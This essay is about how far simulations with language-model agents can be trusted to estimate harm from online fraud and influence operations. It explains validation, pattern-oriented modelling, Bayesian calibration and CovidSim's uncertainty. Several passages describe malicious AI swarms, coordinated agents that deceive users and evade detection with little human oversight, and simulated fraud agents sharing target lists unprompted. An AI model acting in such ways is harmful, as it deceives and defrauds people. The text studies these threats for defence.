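# When simulated populations of language-model agents can be trusted to estimate the risks of online abuse and influence operations

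## Agent-based models, language-model agents and risk estimates

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which the modeller specifies how individual agents behave and interact, and population-level results, such as an epidemic curve or a market crash, follow from what they do. Macal and North (2005), in *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, list stock markets, supply chains, epidemics and the fall of ancient civilisations among the subjects researchers had already modelled this way. In recent years, researchers have also built models in which a large language model generates the agents' actions, some of them to study fraud, propaganda and other organised abuse online. The output is often a number, such as the share of users deceived or how far opinion moved. Simulation researchers have long asked how far such numbers can be trusted, and most of the methods for answering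 that question are older than language models.

The usual teaching example of an agent-based model is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which he first worked out with coins on a checkerboard. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, in which red and blue agents occupy about four fifths of the cells of a 20-by-20 grid. At each step an agent works out what fraction of its neighbours belong to its own group. It stays if the fraction reaches a threshold and otherwise moves to a random empty cell. After many steps the grid can separate into blocks of one colour, even though the rule doesn't require segregation and every agent would accept a mixed neighbourhood. A threshold of 30 per cent can be enough to produce this result.

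### From rules to language models

A Schelling agent follows a rule that anyone can read, and rerunning the program with the same random seed gives the same result, but a language-model agent has no such rule. Its usual design comes from work by Park and colleagues in 2023, and the course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the parts. The persona is a short description of the character's name, age, traits and way of life, which the program includes in every prompt. The memory is a timestamped log of what the agent has perceived, done and concluded. Because the log soon grows long, a retrieval function selects entries by recency, importance and relevance to the present situation, and from time to time the language model condenses the log into more general insights.

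A turn in a simulated social network might start with the program collecting what the agent can currently see, such as three posts in a feed. The program adds the persona and the retrieved memories, then prompts the language model for this person's next action. It translates the answer into an action that the simulation allows, such as replying, sharing, reporting or ignoring. The program then stores the action in the agent's memory and updates what other agents see on their next turn.

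Language-model agents are useful for studying misuse because fraud and propaganda work through words, which these agents can read and write. A rule-following agent needs a number instead, such as a fixed 2 per cent chance of believing a false post. But language-model agents also introduce new errors. Blando and colleagues isolated some of them by changing only how a single agent in the Schelling model counted similar neighbours. The agent used a language model, which read a description of each neighbour and called a function to raise one of two counters. Small models misjudged simple cases, called the wrong function or became unusable when there were several neighbours to count. Larger models passed these checks, and the share of contented agents then followed the same course as in the original, though the simulation took much more computing time. This was a mild test because counting neighbours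 has a right answer, which the experimenters knew, whereas a modeller has no right answer to look up when a simulated pensioner decides whether to trust a stranger.

Modellers can also mix the two kinds of agent, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the split between language-model behaviour and fixed rules as a central design question. The split matters for a risk estimate because a result may come from the language model or from a rule the designers wrote.

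### Why researchers simulate misuse

A misuse ecosystem consists of the offenders, targets, bystanders, platforms and defenders whose interactions determine how much harm a form of abuse does. The offender's output alone, such as the number of posts, is a poor guide to that harm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the operation also aimed to sow distrust, so the finding does not show that it failed completely.

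Experiments on real users would be the direct way to study such a system, but most would be unethical. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) recounts the backlash against a study on Reddit that tested the persuasiveness of AI-written content on users who had not consented. *Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* built a simulator of election manipulation for a similar reason, saying that studying these effects at scale in the real world is "ethically and logistically impractical". In *Game of Phones* (2026), researchers simulated phone scammers and the "baiters" who waste scammers' time, to avoid dealing with real scammers or deceiving real victims. They acknowledge that this made the study less realistic. A scam strategy that succeeds in their simulation would likely fail on actual victims, because the simulated opponents optimise a payoff while people react to psychological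 pressure. The paper presents this limitation as reassurance about misuse, but it also means that the simulation's results may be poor estimates of real risk.

The next obstacle is getting data. Platforms hold the records of who saw what and who reported whom, and Schroeder and colleagues want policy-makers to press platforms to give independent researchers privacy-preserving access. But some threats are so new that there are hardly any records to release.

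The malicious AI swarm is the leading example. Schroeder and colleagues define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to human responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They argue that because defenders cannot see how a swarm makes decisions, agent-based simulation "may be the only reliable window" into its behaviour. They propose placing AI agents in synthetic networks that copy a platform's connections between users, timing of posts and recommendation logic, then using the resulting traces to recalibrate detectors.

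People who cite the article for a programme of pre-election simulations may be relying on an earlier version. In that version, Schroeder and colleagues urged "pre-election high-fidelity swarm-simulation stress-tests" in the abstract and wrote in the body that high-fidelity simulation can stress-test detectors before each election. The version that *Science* published in January 2026 keeps the stress test and the phrase "only reliable window", but drops the election timetable and the words "high-fidelity". The published wording is easier to defend because a modeller cannot demonstrate high fidelity to a swarm that nobody has observed.

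### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. Cooley and Solano, in *Agent-Based Model (ABM) Validation Considerations*, recommend that modellers keep a set of extreme cases with obvious outcomes and rerun them after every major change. For instance, a fraud simulation without offenders should record no losses.

Calibration means setting a model's free parameters so that its output matches observed data. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) strictly separates it from validation, which tests whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose, using data that played no part in the calibration. If a modeller adjusts the gullibility of simulated users until the program produces last year's reported fraud losses, the match is a result of the adjustment and provides no new information.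 Even data set aside for testing can lose their value, since a modeller who has seen them can keep revising the model until it fits. Language models make this problem worse because their training text may already contain the figures later used to test the simulation.

The weakest common check is face validity, the judgement of informed people that the behaviour looks reasonable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a literature review, finds that studies with language-model agents often rely on it. Stronger checks compare output with data. The literature divides these into three kinds, following the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler, as Troitzsch explains in *Validating Simulation Models*. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected, and predictive validity if it matches data that had not yet been collected when the model was run.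 Structural validity also requires the model to produce the right behaviour in the same way as the real system.

Troitzsch illustrates the gap with a model of about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. In 1950 most had a teaching staff that was largely male or largely female, and by the early 1970s the staffs had become mixed. The model has three assumptions. Men and women have equal overall chances of replacing a departing teacher. Men stay in the job about twice as long as women. And the chance that a school's new teacher is a woman depends on the percentage of women already there, ξ, according to

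P(W | ξ) = ν(t) · exp(κξ)

where κ sets how strongly women go to schools that already have many women, and ν(t) is a scaling factor that keeps the overall chances equal at every point in time. With κ at 0.5 the simulated schools mixed much as the real ones had. The real cause was different. Most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls, so they merged the pupils, and the mixing of the staff followed. Troitzsch's verdict is "a nice prediction (or at least retrodiction), but a poor explanation".

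For a historian that may be a tolerable flaw. For a ministry that wanted to speed up the mixing it would have been a serious one, because the model would have ranked policies by their effect on appointments, when the thing to change was the schools. The same trap awaits a fraud simulation that reproduces past losses and then serves to compare countermeasures. (The general problem, that different mechanisms can produce the same observed result, goes by the name of equifinality, and pattern-oriented modelling is one answer to it.)

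### Valid for what?

Sargent (2013) states in *Verification and validation of simulation models* that modellers validate a model for a purpose, and if that purpose is to answer several questions, they have to establish validity for each one separately. A model may also be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Sargent wants modellers to fix the required accuracy before they start building the model or very soon after, so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever accuracy they achieved was enough. Rejecting a valid model is the builder's risk, while accepting an invalid one is the user's risk, which Sargent insists on keeping small. An election authority is the user in this sense if it trusts a bad simulation.

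Sargent's standards also apply to threats that have not yet occurred. When nobody can collect data on the real system's behaviour, modellers usually cannot have very high confidence in a model of it, but they can still explore the model's behaviour thoroughly and compare it with other valid models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* shows that the framework also applies to language-model actors, with added checks on whether the actors behave coherently.

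Social simulation methodologists distinguish seven purposes for a model. Prediction means reliably anticipating data not yet known, with useful accuracy. Explanation traces a possible causal chain from a starting situation to a known outcome, and description records what matters about a particular case. The other four purposes have no direct tie to observed data. Theoretical exposition explores how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, illustration makes an idea clear by example, analogy offers a way of thinking, and social learning helps a group reach a shared understanding. A model that succeeds at one purpose does not necessarily succeed at another. Schelling's model, an illustration, refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. It needed no census data for this, but it could not show what had caused segregation in Chicago. When a group working for the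 Club of Rome published its model of world population and resources in 1972, it wrote that the graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them for forecasts.

The swarm article's passage on simulation also mixes purposes. Simulated swarms can generate useful data for testing a detector only if they leave traces like those of real swarms. But Schroeder and colleagues also hope that repeated tests will reveal the limits of the swarms' persuasive power, which depends on how people respond. A simulation could be good for testing detectors and still be useless for finding those limits.

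### Three kinds of claim

When estimating misuse, it helps to distinguish three kinds of results. A possibility claim is that a behaviour or outcome can occur under stated conditions. A comparative claim is that one tactic, condition or countermeasure leads to more harm than another. An absolute estimate is a figure for the real size or probability of harm.

In a simulation of a payment platform where some agents try to defraud others, several offender agents might begin to share information about promising targets without being instructed to. One run in which this happens is enough to show that language-model agents can do it, provided that the program has passed verification and no prompt suggested the behaviour. The conditions should also be ones that real offenders could arrange. How often the behaviour occurs across runs does not indicate how often it will occur outside the simulation,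 and its absence from fifty runs would not prove it impossible.

Some arithmetic helps with the other two. Let every user receive 20 fraudulent approaches a year, each succeeding independently with probability p. The share of users defrauded at least once is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

which comes to about 2 per cent if p is 0.001 and 5.8 per cent if p is 0.003. Simulated users who fall for three approaches in a thousand, where real people fall for one, therefore almost triple the estimated harm. Now add a warning before each payment that halves p. The share drops from 2 to 1 per cent in the first case and from 5.8 to 3 per cent in the second. The simulation has the level wrong and still gets the comparison right.

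This is the best argument for trusting comparative claims where absolute estimates fail, but it assumes that the warning has the same proportional effect on people as on agents, which needs its own evidence. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that how closely simulated responses resemble human ones statistically is only weakly related to how accurately they reproduce the effect of an intervention, and that gains in resemblance can even reduce that accuracy. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that changing the condition in a prompt can also change who the simulated user is. Agents who see a fraud warning may be older or more cautious than agents who see none, in which case the experiment compares two different populations. The paper proposes checking for this with a negative control, an outcome that the intervention cannot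 affect. For example, if the warning appears to change the users' home town, that is a sign that the populations differ. Specifying the relevant attributes in the persona reduced these unintended changes.

A comparative claim also needs many runs under each condition. Agents within a run influence one another, so a run with a thousand agents counts as only one independent observation. The claim also needs a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when inputs, parameters or design choices change. If the warning works better than an account ban with one language model but worse with another, the ranking reflects the choice of language model rather than the interventions themselves.

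An absolute estimate might be that 2 per cent of the platform's users will lose money to fraud next year. To justify such an estimate, the modeller has to know how many approaches people receive, calibrate p on real cases, test the result on a period or country not used in the calibration, and report a range wide enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. Many victims never report a fraud, so even a model that matched the reported figures perfectly would underestimate the harm.

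## Pattern-oriented modelling and the test of several observations at once

Troitzsch's school model had to reproduce only one observation, the gradual mixing of men and women among the teachers. The pupils had become mixed too. Requiring the model to reproduce both patterns would have meant including pupils, and a mechanism that worked only through the hiring of teachers would have failed. Ecologists have developed this kind of requirement into a method called pattern-oriented modelling, in which modellers design, select and calibrate a model by requiring it to reproduce several observed patterns at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented the method in *Science* when the field had no general framework for designing, testing and analysing agent-based models. The method mainly addresses equifinality, the school model's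 problem, in which different mechanisms or parameter values can produce the same pattern.

### How the method works

UFZ's *The world is not enough* (2005), a press release from the Leipzig research centre where the ecologist Volker Grimm works, describes a pattern as any observation that reveals a non-random structure and so contains information about what produced it. Modellers typically choose two to five patterns at different scales, because a wrong mechanism that happens to reproduce the total is less likely to also reproduce the timing and the individual histories. For online fraud, the patterns might be the share of people who lose money in a year, the share of victims who lose money again, and the way reports bunch together when a new scam appears. The choice of patterns affects the model's design. For example, a modeller who wants to reproduce repeat losses has to give the agents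 a history.

Next, the modeller writes rival versions of the behaviour that matters most and runs the whole model with each. Railsback and Harvey did this in 2002 for trout in a stream. They collected six patterns of habitat choice from the literature and built a model in which these patterns could emerge but were not imposed. They then tried three rules for how a trout chooses its place, and only one produced all six patterns. Under this method, the modeller rejects a rule that misses one pattern, even if it matches the other five.

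The modeller then calibrates the remaining candidates, again using the patterns as filters. Wiegand and colleagues modelled brown bears spreading from Slovenia into the Alps, but their forecast of population growth was very uncertain because they knew the parameters only roughly. They drew many parameter combinations and discarded those whose output did not reproduce an observed pattern in the bears' distribution or in the census series. Usually only 10 to 30 combinations passed every filter, and their forecasts agreed much more closely with one another.

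The last step is to compare the model's predictions with observations that the modellers have not yet used, and preferably did not know about while building it. This is validation in Rykiel's strict sense, and a match here is stronger evidence for the model than any earlier match.

### A primeval forest as the test case

The beech forest model BEFORE is one of the original examples of pattern-oriented modelling. Beech would cover large parts of central Europe if people had left the land alone, but hardly any natural beech forest survives, and a full cycle of growth and decay takes around 250 years. *Reconstructing spatiotemporal dynamics of Central European natural beech forests* (Grimm, Rademacher and colleagues, 2004) reports that the model reproduces two patterns seen in the remnants. The first is that the forest is a mosaic of small areas, 0.3 hectares on average, at different stages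 of development. The second is that each area cycles through three stages with different vertical structures. In the growing stage, many young trees grow under a broken canopy. In the "optimal" stage, the canopy is closed and almost nothing grows beneath it. In the decaying stage, the old trees die and new ones come up.

The BEFORE beech forest model represents both the horizontal space needed to show a mosaic and the height needed to show the three stages. *ODD Description of the BEFORE Beech Forest Model* (Railsback and Grimm, 2011) describes a grid of cells about 14 metres across, each with four layers from seedlings to upper canopy. The model advances in 15-year steps, using if-then rules based on the foresters' knowledge of single trees. A young beech can survive below the canopy for up to 90 years. If a storm topples a tree above it, light comes in and the young tree may fill the gap.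 The falling tree also damages its neighbours downwind, and some of the light slants into adjacent cells.

Matching the mosaic and the cycle is weak evidence for the model, because its designers aimed for both. Rademacher and colleagues got better evidence by looking in the model's output for regularities that had played no part in its design or testing. They found them in the age structure of the canopy and the spatial distribution of canopy trees, and both agreed very well with observations from real forests. Neuert, Rademacher and Grimm give an example in *Buchenwälder wie in der Urzeit*. About 80 per cent of the model's giant beeches, aged 300 years or more, have another giant within 70 metres, except for fairly short periods after extreme storms.

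Neuert and colleagues found that without storms, the model forest develops in synchrony over large areas and fails to produce the mosaic. It goes through recurring phases of about a century in which the canopy is closed everywhere, rather than becoming the random mixture of trees of all ages that one might expect. They traced this to the slanting light, which keeps young trees alive next to a gap, so that these trees quickly fill the next gap above them.

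Some of the forest model's outputs deserve more trust than others. A conservation agency would want to know how large a reserve has to be before it behaves like a primeval forest. Neuert and colleagues put the minimum at about 30 hectares, while the 2004 paper gives an inner area of more than 40 hectares, or 70 hectares in total. The criteria differ somewhat, but nobody can check either figure against a large primeval forest in Germany, because there is none. The tests on age structure and tree positions support the model's mechanism, but the minimum area is a further inference from it.

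### One prevalence figure, three mechanisms

An invented example shows what equifinality can do to a fraud estimate. Suppose a survey finds that 5.8 per cent of adults lost money to fraud in the past year. In model A, everyone has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing money each month. In model B, a tenth of the population has a 7 per cent chance each month and the rest have none. The share of people with at least one loss in twelve months is

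A: 1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8 per cent

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.93¹²) ≈ 5.8 per cent

so the survey fits both models equally well. It could have asked the victims how often they lost money. Someone with a monthly risk p has a chance of 12p(1 − p)¹¹ of losing money in exactly one month of the year, and subtracting this from the chance of at least one loss gives the chance of repeated losses. Among victims, about 2.7 per cent have more than one loss in model A and about 35 per cent in model B. If a third of real victims reported repeated losses, model A would be out.

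The choice between the models matters for policy. Suppose a bank can fully protect a tenth of its customers. In model A this removes a tenth of the harm, whichever customers it picks. In model B, protecting the vulnerable tenth removes all of it, so an agency that had calibrated model A to the prevalence figure could reject a programme that would end the problem. (Model B also assumes that the bank can recognise these customers. If its screening finds only half of them, half the harm remains.)

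Model C produces nearly the same repeat losses as model B, so it would be premature to settle on model B. In model C, nobody is especially vulnerable beforehand. Everyone starts with the 0.5 per cent monthly risk of model A, but fraudsters share the names of people who have paid, so the risk rises to 8 per cent after a first loss.

| | A: equal risk | B: vulnerable tenth | C: risk rises after a loss |
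|---|---|---|---|
| People with a loss within one year | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Victims with more than one loss | 2.7% | 35% | 34% |
| Frauds per 1,000 people in one year | 60 | 84 | 84 |
| People with a loss within two years | 11.3% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| Frauds prevented in the first year by protecting a tenth of people from the start (in B, the vulnerable tenth) | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Frauds prevented in the first year by protecting every victim after the first loss | 3% | 31% | 31% |

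Models B and C agree on prevalence, repeat losses and even the number of frauds, but they rank the two countermeasures in opposite order. Protecting a tenth of people from the start works better in B, and protecting victims after their first loss works better in C. Models can therefore agree on the level of harm and still disagree on a comparison, although a comparative claim can be correct even when the estimated level of harm is wrong, as with the payment warning that halves every risk.

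A two-year survey would distinguish B from C. In B only a tenth of the population can ever lose money, so the fraudsters begin to run out of new victims, and the two-year figure is 8.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent in C. Even without that survey, an agency has some basis for acting, because protecting people after a first loss prevents about 31 per cent of frauds in both models.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

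The fraud models are simple enough to solve by hand. For a model with a dozen parameters, someone has to define "close to the data" and search the possible values systematically. Approximate Bayesian computation is one way to do so. Bayesian statistics begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the various parameter values are before the data come in, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior distribution. This normally takes a formula for the probability of the data given the parameters, and modellers can rarely write one down for an agent-based model. The approximate method replaces the formula with a large number of simulations. van der Vaart, Beaumont and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration and evaluation of individual-based models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, used its simplest version, which goes as follows:

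1. Choose a prior distribution for each parameter.
2. Draw a value for every parameter, run the model with these values, and repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the distance between each run's output and the data.
4. Keep the closest runs. Their parameter values approximate the posterior distribution.

In the fraud example, let s be the share of people at risk and p their monthly risk, and suppose the survey's prevalence figure is the only data. The method will keep runs in which everyone has a risk of 0.5 per cent, half the people have 1 per cent, a quarter have 2.2 per cent, or a tenth have 7 per cent. These runs lie along a curve on a plot of s against p, so the prevalence figure alone cannot determine either parameter. A modeller who reported only the best-fitting pair would not notice this. If everyone at risk has the same constant risk, as in models A and B, adding the share of repeat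 victims solves the problem. That share depends only on p, and once p is known, the prevalence gives s.

Van der Vaart and colleagues applied the method to a model of earthworms that feed, grow and lay cocoons, with 14 parameters and 160 data points from four laboratory experiments. They ran it a million times and kept the 100 closest runs. Their measure of distance was

distance = √ Σⱼ [ (mⱼ − Dⱼ) / sd(mⱼ) ]²

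where Dⱼ is a data point, mⱼ is the model's output for it, and sd(mⱼ) is the standard deviation of that output across all runs. Without this scaling the cocoons, which come in dozens, would have swamped the body masses, which are in hundredths of a gram.

For seven of the 14 parameters, the posterior was clearly narrower than the prior, so the data were informative about them. To investigate the other seven, the researchers treated some of the model's own outputs as data and checked whether the method recovered the parameter values that had produced them. For four parameters, the estimates were uncorrelated with the true values, so experiments of this kind can't determine those parameters even if the model is exactly right.

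The method did recover the remaining three from the artificial data, but not from the real data. In the accepted runs their values rose and fell with those of other parameters, like s and p in the fraud example. One of them was the mass of a cocoon, which correlated with the maximum energy that a worm puts into reproduction. That energy is hard to measure, but anyone can weigh a cocoon, so the analysis also showed which measurement to make next. (Global sensitivity analysis works in the other direction, from the inputs to the output.)

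The method can also compare whole models. Van der Vaart and colleagues wrote a simpler version in which the worms neither move nor store energy, also ran it a million times, and kept the best 200 of the two million runs. Of these, 198 came from the full model. That is strong evidence against the simpler version, but weaker evidence that the full model is good enough. On average, the full model explained only about a third of the variance in the data, and no parameter setting closely matched all four experiments at once.

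Computation is a further limit. One run of the earthworm model took about half a second on a desktop computer, so a million runs would have taken nearly six days, and the researchers used a supercomputer. A language-model simulation with 1,000 agents and 100 turns needs 100,000 model calls per run, or a hundred billion for a million runs. More efficient versions of the method use earlier runs to decide where to search next, but they still need many runs.

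### What ODD and TRACE add

None of this helps outsiders who cannot find out what a model contains. ODD, which stands for "Overview, Design concepts, Details", is a standard format for describing agent-based models in plain language. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out its current version, which has seven elements in a fixed order:

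1. purpose and patterns
2. entities, state variables and scales
3. process overview and scheduling
4. design concepts
5. initialisation
6. input data
7. submodels

A reader should be able to rebuild the model from this description. The protocol's motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does."

Two elements matter most for a risk estimate. Under "design concepts", the modeller states which results emerge from the agents' decisions and which are imposed by the rules. If a rule makes 5 per cent of fraudulent messages succeed, a success rate of 5 per cent is not a finding. The second element, "purpose and patterns", was called "purpose" until the 2020 revision, which added the criteria for deciding whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. According to the guidance, modellers should state patterns so that others can test them, and a purpose such as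 to "explore" or "study" a system is too vague to judge a model by.

ODD describes the finished model, and TRACE documents how the modellers developed and tested it. TRACE stands for "TRAnsparent and Comprehensive model Evaludation", where "evaludation" blends "evaluation" and "validation". Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues (2014) write in *Towards better modelling and decision support* that a TRACE document should give convincing evidence that the model was "thoughtfully designed, correctly implemented, thoroughly tested, well understood" and suited to its use. *Modifying and parameterizing the individual-based model inSTREAM*, a TRACE document for a model of salmon and trout in a Swedish river, lists the eight parts: problem formulation, model description, data evaluation, conceptual model evaluation, implementation verification, model output verification, model analysis and model output corroboration.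 Corroboration is the part to read first, because it compares the model's output with independent data and patterns that the modellers did not use to build it.

Grimm's intended reader in *A tiered guide to communicate modelling, not models* is an official such as a pesticide regulator, who finds a model somewhere in a dossier of thousands of pages and has no training in modelling and no time to check it from scratch. Such officials may reject all models, or accept one because others did before or because it looks all right. Grimm estimates that more than 95 per cent of what modellers do goes undocumented. An election authority given a simulation of an influence campaign would be in much the same position as the regulator.

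A TRACE document usually takes 20 to 30 pages and can exceed 100. *The PAVE pathway*, a guide to discussing models with people who did not build them, calls the format rich and complete but also intimidating, and notes that nobody has documented modellers using it with policy-makers. Grimm suggests starting with a few screening questions about the model's purpose, its assumptions and the evidence for its realism, and keeping the long document for whoever has to check the answers. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends recording the work as it happens, as laboratory scientists do, and compiling the document from the notebook, which also makes the record harder to tidy up afterwards. Both formats make it easier for an outsider to find mistakes in the model.

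### Objections and replies

Critics of pattern-oriented modelling often complain that the modeller chooses both the patterns and what counts as a match. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* tests a model against nine patterns, seven numerical and two yes-or-no, and notes that matching methods differ widely between studies. *Improving treatment outcomes in Ghana with agent-based model*, which simulates how diabetes patients manage their illness, accepts simulated rates that fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of earlier studies. This rule is clear, but smaller studies have wider intervals, so a model can pass more easily when the earlier data are poor.

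Modellers can partly answer this by publishing the patterns in the ODD description, with their reasons for choosing them. They can also show that the patterns rule out some models. Schelling's agents, for instance, do not segregate if they move at random, and when Janssen and colleagues modelled laboratory experiments on a shared resource, neither randomly moving nor purely greedy agents reproduced all four patterns from the experiments. The yearly prevalence in the fraud example is a poor pattern by this standard, because all three models match it.

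The modeller can change the tolerances and see whether the conclusion holds. Van der Vaart and colleagues found that their estimates changed little when they kept ten times as many runs. A deeper problem is that the theory behind approximate Bayesian computation assumes that the tolerance can shrink towards zero, but a model with a structural fault never gets that close to the data. In *Taking error into account when fitting models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, van der Vaart, Prangle and Sibly (2018) introduced a version that allows for such error. It improved the parameter estimates and their credible intervals for a toy example and for the earthworm model.

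A harder objection to answer is that the method eliminates only the rivals somebody thought of. If only A and B had been compared, B would have been accepted and C never considered. *Beyond Corroboration* therefore recommends looking for unexpected patterns as well as reproducing known ones, which is roughly what happened with the age structure and tree positions in BEFORE. Many modellers do not compare rivals at all. *Meeting Grand Challenges in Agent-Based Models* (An, Grimm and Turner, 2020) cites a review of 134 articles on land-use models, none of which compared alternative models of how people make decisions.

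*Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) points out that calibration presupposes an adequate structure, but modellers can judge a structure only with particular parameter values in it. A rule that fails to reproduce a pattern may be wrong, or it may just need different values, so modellers can fairly reject it only after searching through its plausible values. The study adds that the problem is worse with language-model agents, since their behaviour can also depend on prompts, personas, memory and the choice of model.

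Language-model agents also weaken the filters. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that a structurally flawed model of cognition can produce plausible totals even though its mechanism can't be tested directly. Researchers could remove the storms from BEFORE and watch the mosaic disappear, but no one can remove a single belief about strangers from a language model so cleanly. Adding more published patterns wouldn't help much either if the agents reproduced repeat losses only because the model's training text included research on repeat victims. Patterns from unpublished data, or from after the model's training ended, would be a better test.

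Modellers can still compare rival models if they treat each set of instructions as a hypothesis. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) keeps the older practices of comparing candidates, testing sensitivity and registering the design, and also estimates the uncertainty in a rule's effect when a language model interprets the rule. In the fraud example, this means checking the agents before the population. A prompt that describes a tenth of the agents as vulnerable tests model B only if those agents have about a 7 per cent chance of losing money each month and the others almost never lose any.

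## CovidSim and the effect of uncertain inputs on a risk estimate

CovidSim is an agent-based epidemic model whose absolute estimates reached governments during a crisis. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London adapted it in early 2020 from their older model of pandemic influenza. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate how many people Covid-19 would kill in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. The team released the report on 16 March 2020 and presented it to the British government's scientific advisers the same day, a week before Britain went into lockdown.

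### What the simulated people do

CovidSim divides a map of the country into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people whose ages and households match the census. Each person has a school, university or workplace. Infectious people can pass on the virus there, at home, or through random contacts in the community, which are less likely at greater distances. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. An infected person may recover, go to hospital or die, with probabilities that depend on age.

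These agents make no decisions. A policy changes their contact rates by an amount the modellers chose. Under case isolation, for example, 70 per cent of households comply, and their sick members cut contacts outside the home by 75 per cent for a week. The simulation does not include spontaneous changes in behaviour, such as staying at home out of fear. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson explains that the team left these changes out because there were no validated quantitative models of them.

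Ferguson and colleagues expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. They assumed an R0 of 2.4, meaning that one infected person infects 2.4 others on average when nobody is immune. In their model, the best "mitigation" policy, which slowed the epidemic without stopping it, still led to about 250,000 deaths in Britain and needed about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide in an emergency. "Suppression", which used broader measures to make the epidemic shrink, led to between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, depending on R0, the measures and how early they began.

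The report called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". It is less clear how much the report changed British policy. Ferguson writes that the government had in effect chosen suppression the day before the report came out. But his team had already sent officials slides comparing the two strategies, and he believes ministers saw them on the morning of that decision.

### Three sources of error

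An estimate like these can be wrong because of chance, parameters or structure. Who infects whom in the model is random, so two runs with the same settings differ. Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran CovidSim independently for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) and found that chance changed total deaths by around 5 per cent and the date of the peak by about five days. Parameters such as the compliance rate may have the wrong values. The structure is wrong if the model leaves out or misrepresents something important. According to Ferguson, none of the models that university groups supplied to the government's advisers before the lockdown explicitly represented care homes. CovidSim therefore could not have shown an outbreak in a care home, whatever its parameter values.

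If a modeller runs the program n times with the same parameter values and averages the results, the expected squared error is roughly

σ²/n + τ² + b²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, τ is the standard deviation that comes from not knowing the parameters, and b is the bias from a wrong structure. (This treats the three errors as independent.) Only the first term shrinks as n grows. Suppose σ is 5 per cent of the predicted deaths, τ is 38.7 per cent and b is zero. The typical error is then 39.0 per cent with one run and 38.7 per cent with a hundred.

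Modellers can also vary the parameter values from run to run to see how large τ is, but reducing τ requires better measurements of the parameters. Removing b requires changing the model.

### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Global sensitivity analysis shows which measurements would help most. The modeller varies all the uncertain inputs together across their plausible ranges and works out how much of the variance in the output comes from each. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, which for an input Xᵢ and an output Y is

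Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, we fix Xᵢ at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. We then repeat this for the other values of Xᵢ and take the variance of the averages.

Suppose that in a simple fraud model people receive either 10 or 30 fraudulent approaches a year, each approach succeeds with a probability of either 1 or 2 in a thousand, and all four combinations are equally likely. The number of frauds per 1,000 people is then 10, 20, 30 or 60, with a variance of 350. The average is 15 frauds with 10 approaches and 45 with 30, and the variance of these two averages is 225. The number of approaches therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. The same calculation gives 29 per cent for the success rate. The remaining 7 per cent is an interaction, since a higher success rate adds more frauds when there are more approaches.

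An agency that could afford only one survey should therefore use it to count approaches. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis in Epidemic Modelling using Polynomial Chaos* (2021) also uses Sobol indices, with early Danish Covid data, to find the inputs worth knowing more precisely. But the inputs' shares of the variance depend on the ranges that the modeller chose. If earlier data had already narrowed the number of approaches to either 18 or 22, that number would account for only 8 per cent of the variance, and the success rate would account for 91 per cent.

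### From 940 parameters to three

In February 2021 computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an uncertainty study of CovidSim. They counted 940 input parameters, far too many to vary together. Testing just two values for each of 20 parameters would require more than a million combinations. *VECMAtk* (2020), which presents software for such studies, used 15,121 samples to analyse only six parameters of another Covid simulator.

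Many of CovidSim's parameters, such as those for vaccines, had no effect in this application. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team selected 60 that seemed worth testing and grouped them into interventions, disease and geography. They explored these with an adaptive method, which starts with one value for every parameter and adds more only where they noticeably change the output. This narrowed the 60 parameters to 19. The team gave each of these a range from data or expert judgement, treated all values within it as equally likely, and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

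The researchers compared the uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs with the uncertainty in its predicted deaths using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They divided the coefficient's average over time for predicted deaths by its average across the 19 inputs.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases at which distancing and closures start / stop | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
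| Average variation of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
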